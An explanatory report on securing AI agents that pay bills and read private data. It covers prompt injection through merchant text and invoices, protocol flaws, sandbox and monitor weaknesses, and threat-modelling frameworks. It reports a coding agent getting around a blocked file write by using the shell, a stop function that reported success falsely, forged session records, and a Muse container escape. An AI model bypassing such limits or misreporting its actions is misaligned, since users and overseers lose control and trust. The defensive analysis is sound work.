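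A dishonest merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The system turns this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen shows a camera expected to cost $50, presents the rest as headroom, and gives no warning. The user agrees. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature on the transaction is valid.

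The attacker controlled only the merchant's text and the output of its tool. The system had no fixed rule for comparing the mandate with the user's request. Aviv and colleagues recommend adding such a rule outside the model, along with a screen that shows the exact maximum amount and clearly indicates when the mandate allows payment to any payee. The merchant could then still report a fee in its text, but could not raise the user's limit by doing so.

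Their ratings deserve less confidence than the demonstration. Each score is the average of a conventional severity score and a score for features of AI agents, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations and not known crimes. For poisoned context, the kind of attack the merchant used, this gives

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2,

and the high band begins at 7.0. The second score is the sum of ten judgements, each 0, 0.5 or 1. If the researchers had rated a single one half a point lower, the result would have been 6.9, or medium. They also had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the study says little about how often such attacks would work on a finished product.

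In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in the rules of AP2 and three other protocols. They translated parts of each protocol into a mathematical model and used Tamarin, a program that searches every possible run of the model for one that breaks a stated requirement. They assumed that an attacker can read and change network messages, and that the agent itself may make valid requests the user never intended. They found 40 previously undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2.

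A payee list offers less protection if a different merchant can pass for one on the list. AP2's published software compared two merchants by their identification numbers only if both had one. Otherwise it compared their names and websites, which a merchant can change. In a test, the software accepted a different merchant with the same name and website as the listed one. Jiang and colleagues note that other systems later in the payment process might still detect the difference. Requiring an authenticated identification number for every merchant would fix the flaw.

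Payments can also go wrong without an attacker. In a test of the Machine Payments Protocol, a payment succeeded but the delivery failed, and a simple retry paid a second time. In the invoice task, the payment service's reply might get lost after the money has gone out. An agent that keeps trying until it sees a receipt could then pay the plumber twice, for a total of 360 euros. The usual remedy is to give each payment a reference and reuse it for any retry, so that the service returns the earlier result instead of charging again. The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires such a reference in its main web version but not in its version for MCP tools.

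These 40 flaws are in specifications, and Jiang and colleagues do not count them as vulnerabilities in working products. They did test the 13 new findings for a protocol called x402 against three software implementations. Five appeared in all three, and the other eight appeared in only one, because the other implementations had extra checks or lacked the relevant feature.

### What caps, payee lists and mandates stop

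| Attack | Spending cap | Payee list | Signed mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice has a false account number but the usual amount | No protection | Stops it if the list contains the account number and not just the name | No protection if the number was false before she signed |
| The amount is 1,800 euros instead of 180 | Stops it if the cap is lower | No protection | No protection if she signs the larger amount |
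| A compromised component changes the payee after approval | Limits the loss | Stops it if the new payee isn't listed | Stops it if the payment service checks the mandate |
| Someone reuses an old approval | Limits the loss if it covers a whole month | No protection if the payee is the same | Stops it if the verifier rejects used mandates |
| A listed tradesman bills for work he never did | Limits the loss | No protection | No protection |
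| The assistant emails bank statements to a stranger | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A cap on each payment still leaves the user open to small thefts, such as the fees of a few dollars that Zscaler found on malicious websites. A monthly cap is better at catching repeated charges, but it has to be high enough to cover unexpected expenses, such as a boiler repair.

For the invoice, a payee list is the most useful of the three controls, as long as the runtime stores it where the model can't add entries. It protects the user least when she pays somebody for the first time or when a business changes banks, so a fraudster will claim that the plumber has a new account. The user can then call the plumber on a number she already had, since the number in the email may also be the fraudster's.

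Mandates mainly protect an approved transaction against later changes. They are most valuable when several companies handle a payment and don't trust one another. They help less when the user's bank already shows her the payee and the amount on a secure screen.

### Who bears the loss

Payment law mostly asks whether the customer authorised the payment, and legislators wrote much of it before software could shop on its own.

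In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer whose card or login is stolen and used loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she may also be liable for later ones.

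This protection doesn't cover a transfer that she makes herself because a fraudster deceived her. It also doesn't cover a transfer by someone she gave the means of access to, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The American user who confirms the false account number would therefore probably have no claim under this rule. Her liability for credit card use is limited to $50 only if the card was used without her authority.

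Douglas J. Wood, a media and technology attorney, argues in the CBS News article that giving an agent a card makes it an authorised user. If the agent misreads an instruction or overspends, he thinks the issuer will say that the customer authorised the agent, and that federal law would not protect the customer. This is one lawyer's opinion about an agent that exceeds its instructions. Liability is harder to settle when a stranger's hidden text steers the agent, because the customer never authorised the stranger. A bank could still reply that the customer gave the agent access and that the agent made the payment.

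In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most 50 euros, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used her login does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment, which could help her if an assistant paid without asking. If she confirmed the payment, she authorised it, and the bank has normally met its obligation if it sent the money to the account number on the order. It may still have to refund her if it did not carry out the required check of the payee's name.

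British law is similar for unauthorised payments, with a limit of £35, but it is more generous to people tricked into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most such victims up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. A British user who confirmed the false number would probably get most or all of her money back unless she had been grossly careless. The scheme is designed for customers who were deceived themselves, and it is less clear what happens when a criminal deceives only the user's assistant, which she has allowed to pay invoices without showing them to her.

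Product terms can leave the user to bear any loss the bank doesn't refund. Muse's terms make her responsible for what the agent does. Meta requires her to approve each purchase, which protects her from unexpected purchases but also gives Meta and the card issuer a record of her consent that they could use against her.

Better records could therefore help either side in a dispute. A record of the camera purchase would support the customer's complaint if it included the original request for "no more than $50", but would support the merchant if it included only the $80 mandate.

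### Apple's new permissions for agents

The underlying conventional operating system decides which apps and files an assistant can reach, and macOS has offered users fairly coarse choices. *Full Disk Access* opens nearly everything, including data from other apps such as Mail, Messages and Safari. Shivam (2026) explains in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that Apple meant it for programs such as backup software. Unlike a backup program, which copies the files, an agent can interpret them and act on what it finds.

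Apple warned in October 2026 that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that customers did not fully understand. *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026) reports that Apple expected the risks to "grow substantially" as agents became more capable and autonomous. OpenAI's Mac app, for example, needs this permission for an optional feature that reads and sends the user's text messages.

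The new controls followed on 16 November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) describes the main changes. Apple split a broad setting called Device Control and Data Access into *Accessibility*, for assistive technology, and *System & App Protection Override*, for programs that control other apps. Users can limit access to particular apps or folders and make a program ask each time. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another through the override.

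*Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, from International Business Times Australia, gives the example that a user could use these settings to let an agent work in Mail but not in Messages. The settings give users better control over what they permit, but they don't help the system work out what a user intends, because an agent with access to Mail can still read the fraudster's invoice and treat it as genuine.

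The changes also leave older permissions in force. If a user gave Muse broad access in September, Muse keeps that access until she reviews it. According to *macOS 27.3*, an article on a German Apple news site, users can also switch off the new warnings with typed commands, but they then lose some of the new controls.

Early testers have complained that they can't dismiss the indicator, which also appears for harmless tools that arrange windows. Apple applies the rules to every app that requests these permissions, so users may overlook the warnings about agents among all the others. The public release was due in December.

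### Signal's demand for an opt-out

Apple's new controls all leave the choice to the computer's owner. Signal wants app developers to have a say too. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called for developer-level opt-outs in July 2025 (Observer, *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat*, 2025). She repeated the call on 20 November 2026, days after Reuters reported that Muse could read Signal messages through permissions granted during setup.

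Signal asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for a documented way to block AI systems from an app's screen content, files, notifications and programming interfaces without breaking the app. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) adds that Signal wants tools to restrict agents from other companies, such as Muse. Signal also asked for better documentation, because its developers had spent months working out how the assistants on Android and iOS access app data.

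In the meantime, Signal has added its own block. On iOS 27, it prevents screenshots inside the app by default, and on Android it does so when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* notes that an agent can still read notifications or search files, and that it can read the conversation on the other person's phone if that person has turned the protection off.

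Signal cannot reliably block screenshots on a Mac. It advises Mac users to manually add Signal to Siri's list of excluded apps, which keeps Apple's assistant from using the app's content unprompted. The list does not apply to Muse.

The platform companies have not publicly agreed to the demand. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that Apple, Google and Microsoft did not immediately respond to requests for comment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*, Signal said it was in discussions with Apple and Google and was "cautiously optimistic" about some of the platforms. Meta said in response to the Reuters report that agents have to see and operate people's computers to be useful, and that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly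 grant.

Meta's argument is somewhat persuasive when an agent handles only its owner's data. A developer's veto could stop a user from getting help with her own messages, and a crude veto might also block the screen readers that blind people rely on, since agents use the same accessibility functions. But the other people in a conversation have not given Muse permission and have no setting that controls an agent on someone else's phone, so their privacy currently depends on what their friends allow.

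## Limits enforced outside the model

The runtime can enforce a list of approved payees even after a stranger's email has misled the central model, provided the model can't edit the list. A standing instruction to pay only approved payees may fail in the same situation, because it depends on the model following it.

This difference is the reason for treating the model as untrusted. Outsiders can steer its output, and nobody knows how to prevent this entirely. The model weighs any instruction in its context against all the other text there, including the text the instruction is supposed to guard against. Something other than the model must therefore enforce any rule that has to hold every time. Even a model that isn't malicious and resists 998 attacks out of 1,000 is untrusted in this sense, because the user can't know in advance which two will succeed.

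### What only the model can judge

Fixed code doesn't understand what the user meant. Suppose she asks the assistant to pay the plumber unless he has charged for the appointment he missed. Only something that understands language can read the invoice and decide. A list of approved payees would allow the payment either way. Fixed rules also block legitimate actions, such as paying the plumber's new account when he really has changed banks.

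The objection shows that code can't replace the model, but the runtime can still limit how much money leaves the account while the model interprets the request. If the runtime allows only payments to the plumber's known account, up to 200 euros a month, a misread invoice costs the user at most 200 euros, and the money goes to someone she can ask to return it.

This leaves two problems. The model can still do the wrong thing within the limits, such as paying for the missed appointment. Somebody also has to write the limits. The user can't foresee every case, and a model that drafts the limits for her may misunderstand what she wants. The model may also be misled if it has already read a stranger's text. In the test of AP2, a merchant's terms raised the ceiling for a $50 camera to $80. The safest time to draft a limit is before the model has read any outside text.

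### The protections that agents lack

Conventional operating systems have enforced limits on untrusted programs for decades. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of these protections agents have. It found that, by default, whatever an agent's model outputs runs with the full authority of the computer's user. The title likens this to running in ring 0, a processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs.

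They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | It works essentially as in an operating system | Reading files | 11 |
| Degraded | Agents can do the job, but the limits on it hold only while the model cooperates or nobody goes around them | A folder restriction in only one tool | 26 |
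| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Changed | It behaves differently, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply | A log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |

Most of the missing mechanisms are protections. Of the 11 intact ones, seven provide ordinary functions, and the other four protect only the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on.

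The figure of 65 is a poor measure of danger, because a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. Most verdicts also rest on the researchers' own analysis of documents and designs. Their experiments on 25 mechanisms confirmed 16 verdicts, made seven more precise and changed two from missing to degraded.

#### The audit of defences

Li and colleagues also judged common defences by the three requirements for a reference monitor.

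| Defence | Checks every access | Resists tampering | Simple enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the standing instructions | No | No | No |
| Marking outside text in the context | No | No | No |
| Training the model to separate or rank instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Intercepting tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Capability limits on tools | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information flow control | Yes | Yes | Partly |
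| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The defences in the first three rows act through the model, so text that misleads the model can defeat them. The others run outside it. The grades are judgements about designs, not measurements of how well any product works. Training can still be worthwhile, since it has greatly reduced how often prompt injection succeeds in published tests. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can see and change on the computer, also has limits, because it protects only the routes it covers.

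#### A refused write and a forged record

The experiments show why limits need to cover every tool an agent can use. They tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the permitted folder, but its shell, which runs typed commands, did not. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The model found another way to finish its task, much like the research agent in the Medicare case, and nobody had planted an instruction to do so.

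In scripted tests with the least restrictive permission setting, all three agents could write outside the folder through a shell command. By default, Codex CLI uses a sandbox enforced by the computer's kernel, which can cover the shell as well as the file tool. Similarly, a spending limit in the payment tool isn't enough if the model can also use a browser with a saved card, so the limit has to cover every way the model can spend money.

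In another experiment, the researchers added a forged record, in the correct format, to the saved sessions that an agent reloads when its user resumes earlier work. Each of the three agents loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. In the invoice task, such a record could make it appear that the user had already confirmed a new account number. The forger needs write access to the user's files, which a malicious skill may have but a stranger with only an email address does not.

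Other tests found weaknesses in limits that a user might rely on. Claude Code's function for stopping a task reported success while the process kept running. All three agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, so a runtime that enforces a monthly spending cap should use its own clock. A false date written in a file had no effect in 30 runs, because the model checked the date. The model's own checks can therefore make up for a missing safeguard, but the user can't count on them.

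Li and colleagues studied tools for programmers, so their findings may not apply to personal assistants. They tested whether a boundary holds, often with a script in place of the model, but did not measure how often an attacker would get past it. Most tests with a real model had only five runs, and the same result in all five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

### Attacks on four assistants

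Pirch and colleagues tested the kind of personal assistant that *Ring-0 by Default* leaves out. They attacked OpenClaw, IronClaw (a security-focused rewrite), Nanobot (a deliberately small version) and NemoClaw (Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container). They restored each assistant to a clean state before every attack and monitored it from the operating system's kernel, so they could see what it did without relying on its own reports.

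Some of the 16 attacks came through a malicious skill, and the rest came through messages from a person the assistant had accepted as a contact. The table shows how many succeeded.

| What the attacks tested | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and programs run | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
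| Protection of passwords, settings and program code | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Control over outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, because those systems lacked the features involved. IronClaw's total is therefore low partly because it has fewer features.

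Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, stopped none of the five attacks in the third row, while Nanobot, with its optional sandbox switched on, stopped them all. NemoClaw's container stopped four of the five but none of the attacks in the second row. The container separates the assistant from the rest of the computer, but the users and skills inside it still share data.

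All four assistants gave one user's secret to another user and sent messages to strangers on an attacker's instructions. The leak between users matters little to someone who shares the assistant with nobody, but the messages to strangers matter to everyone because a message can contain a bank statement. NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses but left the message channel open, so an attacker could have used that instead.

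The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in up to three attempts. They used Qwen3.5, an open model that usually followed the attacker's instructions. This was a reasonable choice for studying what happens once a model follows such instructions, but it makes the totals a poor guide to everyday risk. When they repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only 5 of 16 worked. They didn't adapt the attacks to that model, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

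IronClaw's total fell only from seven to six. A cautious model therefore helped most in systems whose runtime enforced the fewest limits. The remaining attacks on IronClaw used gaps in the runtime that a better model rarely closed.

### Isolation, capabilities and information flow control

These three techniques all limit what a misled model can do, but they control different things.

*Isolation* prevents one component from reading or changing another's data except through a defined channel. In the invoice task, the component that reads mail could run without access to the bank. Pirch and colleagues propose extending isolation to the model's context by giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs. None of the four assistants did this.

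In operating-system research, a *capability* is an unforgeable token that permits a specific use of a specific resource. A program without a token for the mailbox can't open it, even if someone persuades the program to try. For the plumber, the runtime could issue a capability for one payment of up to 200 euros to one account. Computer scientists developed capabilities partly to deal with confused deputies.

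*Information flow control* follows the data. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may see it, and anything computed from several values inherits the restrictions of all of them. If the system combines values *a* and *b* into *c*, then

sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Suppose only the user and the bank may see the balance, and only the user and the plumber may see the invoice. Only the user may read a message that draws on both. If the model tries to send that message to the plumber, the runtime blocks it, even though the plumber is an approved contact and the mail tool is working normally.

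| Technique | What it controls | What it stops in the invoice task | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Which components can reach each other | The mail reader opens the bank account | A false account number passed on through the permitted channel |
| Capabilities | Which actions a component can take | A payment of 1,800 euros | A payment within the limit for work the plumber never did |
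| Information flow control | Where data can go and what it can influence | The balance reaches the plumber | A false number that the user has confirmed |

Labels also cause problems because their restrictions accumulate as the system combines data. A long task can end with results that the system is not allowed to send to anyone. The system then needs exceptions, and the user or a rule has to decide each one correctly.

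### The invoice task in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that combines isolation with information flow control. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to use two models, one that plans and never sees outside text, and one that reads outside text but can't call tools. It adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and tracks the data. The name refers to capabilities, which in CaMeL are labels attached to data.

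For the plumber's invoice, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest invoice, extracts the amount and account number, checks the balance and makes the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores the email as a value. The planning model doesn't see the email.
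3. The reading model receives the email and has to return an amount and an account number in a fixed form.
4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the email.
5. Before the payment call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy written as ordinary code. It then makes the payment, refuses it or asks the user.

An attacker who hid a request for the bank statements would not get them here. The program contains no step that sends mail, the planning model never reads the request, and the reading model has no tools. The attacker can influence the values in the program but can't add a step to it.

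The fraudster can still supply a false account number, which the reading model would extract correctly. If the policy accepts any account number from an invoice, he gets his 180 euros. If it requires a number from the user or her address book, the payment stops until she confirms it. CaMeL can show her that the number came from an email, but not whose account it is.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what the paper calls provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The defence thus reduced task completion by about seven percentage points, a modest loss for a bank assistant. An earlier version of the paper gave CaMeL's completion rate as 67%.

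The proof holds only if the interpreter has no relevant flaws, the tools label their data correctly, and the policies forbid the right things. CaMeL also doesn't protect users from false statements in the text they read. If an email causes the reading model to write a wrong summary, the summary still reaches the user because no tool call breaks a policy.

The fixed program also limits the system, because a request such as "do whatever the plumber asks for in the email" can't become a complete plan until the email has been read. If the policies stop the system too often, the user has to approve many actions and becomes less attentive.

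Later researchers have mainly tried to make planning more flexible. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that works step by step. The runtime hides untrusted results behind variable names, so the planner can react to trusted results without reading untrusted ones. The planner can change its plan when, for example, the bank reports that the balance is too low.

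*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each action, and the screen may show hostile text. In this design, the model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what it might find. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker who controlled part of the screen could also push the agent into a legitimate but wrong branch. If the plan for the invoice had a branch for a change of bank details, a fraudster would only have to trigger it.

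### Muse's design and its record

Meta also designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the user's virtual machine as two security domains. The agent's runtime, its files and the programs it runs are in a container. The services that protect the user run outside it, because the agent has to process untrusted data. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the container has only ordinary rights outside it.

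The stored credentials are also outside the container, and the agent uses them without seeing them. Everything the agent sends to the internet must pass through a component called Sentinel. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action and asks the user if none does. Other models outside the container inspect the text going to and from the central model for signs of prompt injection.

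In the invoice task, this design would protect the user's card number and would probably stop the agent from sending her bank statements to an unknown server. But if she has allowed Muse to send email without asking, a statement could still leave through her email account unless the system also checks message contents. If the agent tried to pay the wrong account, she would see a normal approval request.

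#### Flaws in the barriers

The barriers are software, and researchers have found flaws in most of them. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several ways out of the virtual machine in the weeks before Muse's release. According to internal documents and an unnamed Meta source, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. Some of the flaws were in the Linux software Meta uses to run the virtual machines.

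Meta's engineers fixed these flaws before anyone is known to have used them, and restricted which internal systems the machines could contact. The anonymous source described some of the protections as "half-baked" and rushed. That is one person's judgement, but an internal post by Meta executives confirms a sudden rise in reported escapes and a hurried effort to fix them.

In a later test, described in TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, the security company NebuSec got Muse to process a malicious web page and ran its own code in the agent's container. A weakness in Sentinel then let NebuSec send conversations and stored memories to an outside server. NebuSec used further flaws in Linux to break out of the container, reach the login credentials and bypass Sentinel's restrictions entirely. It didn't reach other users' machines or the underlying computer. Meta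 fixed the flaws, and there is no sign that criminals used them.

In this test, the design hid the credentials from the model but not from an attacker who controlled the whole virtual machine. Giving each user a separate machine limited the damage to one person, but that user would still have lost nearly everything Muse held about her.

In September, another researcher reported a flaw that could expose a user's virtual machine, including her emails and files, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The attacker first had to get the user to ask Muse about a malicious link. The user then had to press "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, so the last barrier depended on her being willing to read it. Meta lowered its severity rating for the flaw and made the warning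 more prominent.

By November, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid bug reports, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The largest award, $300,000, was for a flaw in a login check, not in a model. The check trusted any request carrying a certain marker, and outsiders could send such requests after Meta changed its network. About four months before the launch, the researcher could read access tokens and conversations on test machines used by Meta's staff.

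These reports show that moving a limit out of the model makes the user dependent on ordinary software security. The move is still worthwhile, because developers can usually find the cause of a flaw in code and remove it, but they can't do this with a model's tendency to follow a stranger's text. The reports don't show how many flaws remain, and a company that pays well for reports will receive more of them.

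#### Meta's own access

These barriers restrict the agent and outside attackers but not Meta, which operates the virtual machines and could technically look inside them. Sheasha also writes that Muse sends limited data out of the machine to run the model and monitor the service.

The version with user-held encryption keys, which Meta promised for later in 2026, would also cover the user's conversations with Muse, but the central model would still have to receive readable text. How much the encryption protects will therefore depend partly on where the model runs and who can inspect that computer.

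### Monitors that are themselves models

Fixed rules can't catch every harmful action, so several companies use a second model to check the actions the central model proposes. This monitor runs outside the central model but has some of the same weaknesses.

The runtime can guarantee that every action goes to the monitor and that no action runs without the monitor's approval. Li and colleagues tested the second guarantee in Claude Code and Codex CLI by simulating five kinds of failure, including a lost connection and a garbled reply. Both agents blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

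The runtime can't guarantee that the verdict is correct. Both monitors read the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote. The Codex CLI monitor also reads tool output and the agent's own justification, so a stranger's text can reach the monitor the same way it reached the agent. The agent can also write to the file that stores this monitor's verdict. The researchers didn't try to get a harmful action approved, so their tests don't show how easy that would be.

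A second model does reduce the risk, but often by less than its error rate suggests. Suppose hidden text misleads the agent once in 100 attempts, and the monitor misses one harmful action in 20. If the two errors were independent, an attack would get past both once in

100 × 20 = 2,000 attempts.

But the attacks that reach the monitor have already fooled a language model. If half of these also fool the monitor, an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts rather than once in 2,000. Using a different model as the monitor may help, although some attack wordings work on many models.

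A researcher built a web page that imitated messages from the browsing tool of Meta's Muse agent, and the agent then did things its safeguards should have blocked. eWEEK reports that Meta says its classifiers now detect this attack and 100 variations of it, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Even if the claim is true, an attacker can try other variations, and adaptive attacks have defeated most published filters.

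A monitor is safest when it can refuse an action but can't permit one that a fixed rule forbids. If the runtime requires both the payee list and the monitor to accept a payment, the user is at least as well protected as with the list alone, even if an attacker fools the monitor. The main drawback is then false alarms. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the monitors approved 44 of 45 harmless actions. Claude Code's monitor refused the other one and returned a message that the agent could try another tool, which is poor advice for an agent that might be under attack.

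Developers also have to decide how much the monitor should read. If it sees only the user's request and the payment call, the fraudster's email can't reach it directly. It may notice that 1,800 euros is a lot for a plumber, but it can't tell that the account number is false. If it also reads the invoice and earlier correspondence, it can detect that the number has changed, but it will also read the fraudster's explanation for the change, which could mislead it.

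## What a threat model for such a system must contain

A *threat model* is a written account of what the system protects, from whom, by which routes of attack and under which assumptions, and of what risk remains when the controls work as planned. What the user could lose and who is likely to target it determine, for example, whether a monitor should read only the payment call or the whole correspondence behind it.

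A list of attacks omits most of what a threat model must contain. It may include hidden instructions in email without specifying whether a particular assistant reads email or what it could do afterwards. A set of controls may include a spending cap without specifying which attack the cap should stop or what happens if it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing such sets for AI, called control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes them as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" adapted from a general baseline. A compliance check establishes only that required controls exist, so an assistant could pass a check for logging even if its model can rewrite the log.

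A threat model doesn't protect users by itself. OpenClaw's developers have a formal one, yet their assistant stopped none of the attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried. Pirch and colleagues attribute this to gaps between the project's security plans and its code. For example, OpenClaw's audit function recognised only one of several valid spellings of a risky command.

The security engineer Adam Shostack reduces threat modelling to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? The modeller answers the first by marking every point where data or authority passes from one party to another. In the invoice task, an account number passes from the plumber to the model and then to the payment tool, and an approval passes from the user's phone to the runtime. At each point, the modeller asks what happens if the sender provides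 false information, if someone alters the message on the way, or if the receiver fails. She can then prevent the failure, limit the damage, transfer the loss to someone else, such as a bank, or accept it.

### What the public frameworks contribute

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, helps with the second question. Its letters stand for six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Checking the invoice assistant against each category turns up threats that people tend to forget, such as repudiation, where the provider and the user disagree about whether she approved a payment. STRIDE works best for components with a fixed specification, and a model paying for an appointment the plumber missed doesn't fit any of the categories well.

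OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of the top ten security risks for AI agents in December 2025. It includes memory poisoning, malicious components and users' excessive trust in agents, none of which STRIDE mentions by name. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and its case studies help a modeller check that an attack path is more than speculation. Neither shows what a particular user's connected accounts expose. Because ATLAS covers attackers' methods, it is also of little use for errors that involve no attacker, such as an assistant inventing a bank balance.

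NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) announced the draft with a new index of attacks on agents and is taking comments until 18 December. The classification gives modellers a shared vocabulary, but a user still has to work out which entries apply to her. NIST also plans controls for single agents and groups of agents in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI). In October 2026, the only overlay text on the project's page was an outline for predictive AI.

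The ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) are the closest match to a personal assistant's needs. They cover consumer products as well as companies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be kept in a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

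US government guidance defines a "control incident" in a way that excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor, and this gap matters to victims. The definition comes from practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident is a significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's limits, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. If an attacker causes the same transaction through prompt injection, it counts as instructed because an adversary directed it.

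This distinction helps a laboratory investigate why its agent misbehaved. But the user sees only that 180 euros have gone to a stranger, and can't tell at first whether a hidden instruction, a backdoor or the model's own overreach caused the loss. Her threat model should therefore start from the loss and consider every possible cause. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) likewise complains that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

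NIST may close part of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident guidance, with one part for attacks on AI systems and possibly another for misuse and malfunction. NIST is considering the second part because a technically secure system can still cause harm through an unsafe decision.

### Four published threat models

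The threat models that researchers publish with their designs are more specific than these frameworks. Pirch and colleagues wrote theirs to test existing assistants. *AgenticOS* is a conceptual design in which an agent must declare what it needs before it starts. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a security layer between an agent and all its models, tools and memory. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a working runtime in which an agent can write new tools for itself without gaining new permissions.

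| Threat model | What the authors trust | What they assume is hostile | What they exclude or leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirch and colleagues | The pairing of contacts with the assistant; the host computer, which the attacker can't access directly | The model; messages from contacts; skills, files and websites; an attacker who knows the source code and default settings | Attacks on the web control page; physical access to the hardware |
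| *AgenticOS*, by Zhao and colleagues | Hardware isolation; a minimal kernel; cryptography; task declarations, policies and human approvals | An agent process under an attacker's full control; poisoned components and tool results; harmful combinations of permitted actions | Complete removal of covert channels; responsibility for high-risk decisions |
| *AgentKernel*, by Zou and colleagues | The registry that issues agent identities; the security layer and its keys; the host's kernel | Incoming text; malicious tools and skills; poisoned memory; impersonators; careless settings | Physical attacks; compromise of the host's kernel; poor decisions that break no rule |
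| *Agent libOS*, by Zhang | The runtime and host; the database administrator; connected providers within their declared roles; the person who approves an action | Model output; documents and tool results; generated skills and code | Changes to the model's plan; recipients who pass data on; effects that nobody can reverse |

These exclusions are reasonable in research papers, which need to state what a mechanism can guarantee, but the user still bears the losses from whatever they leave out.

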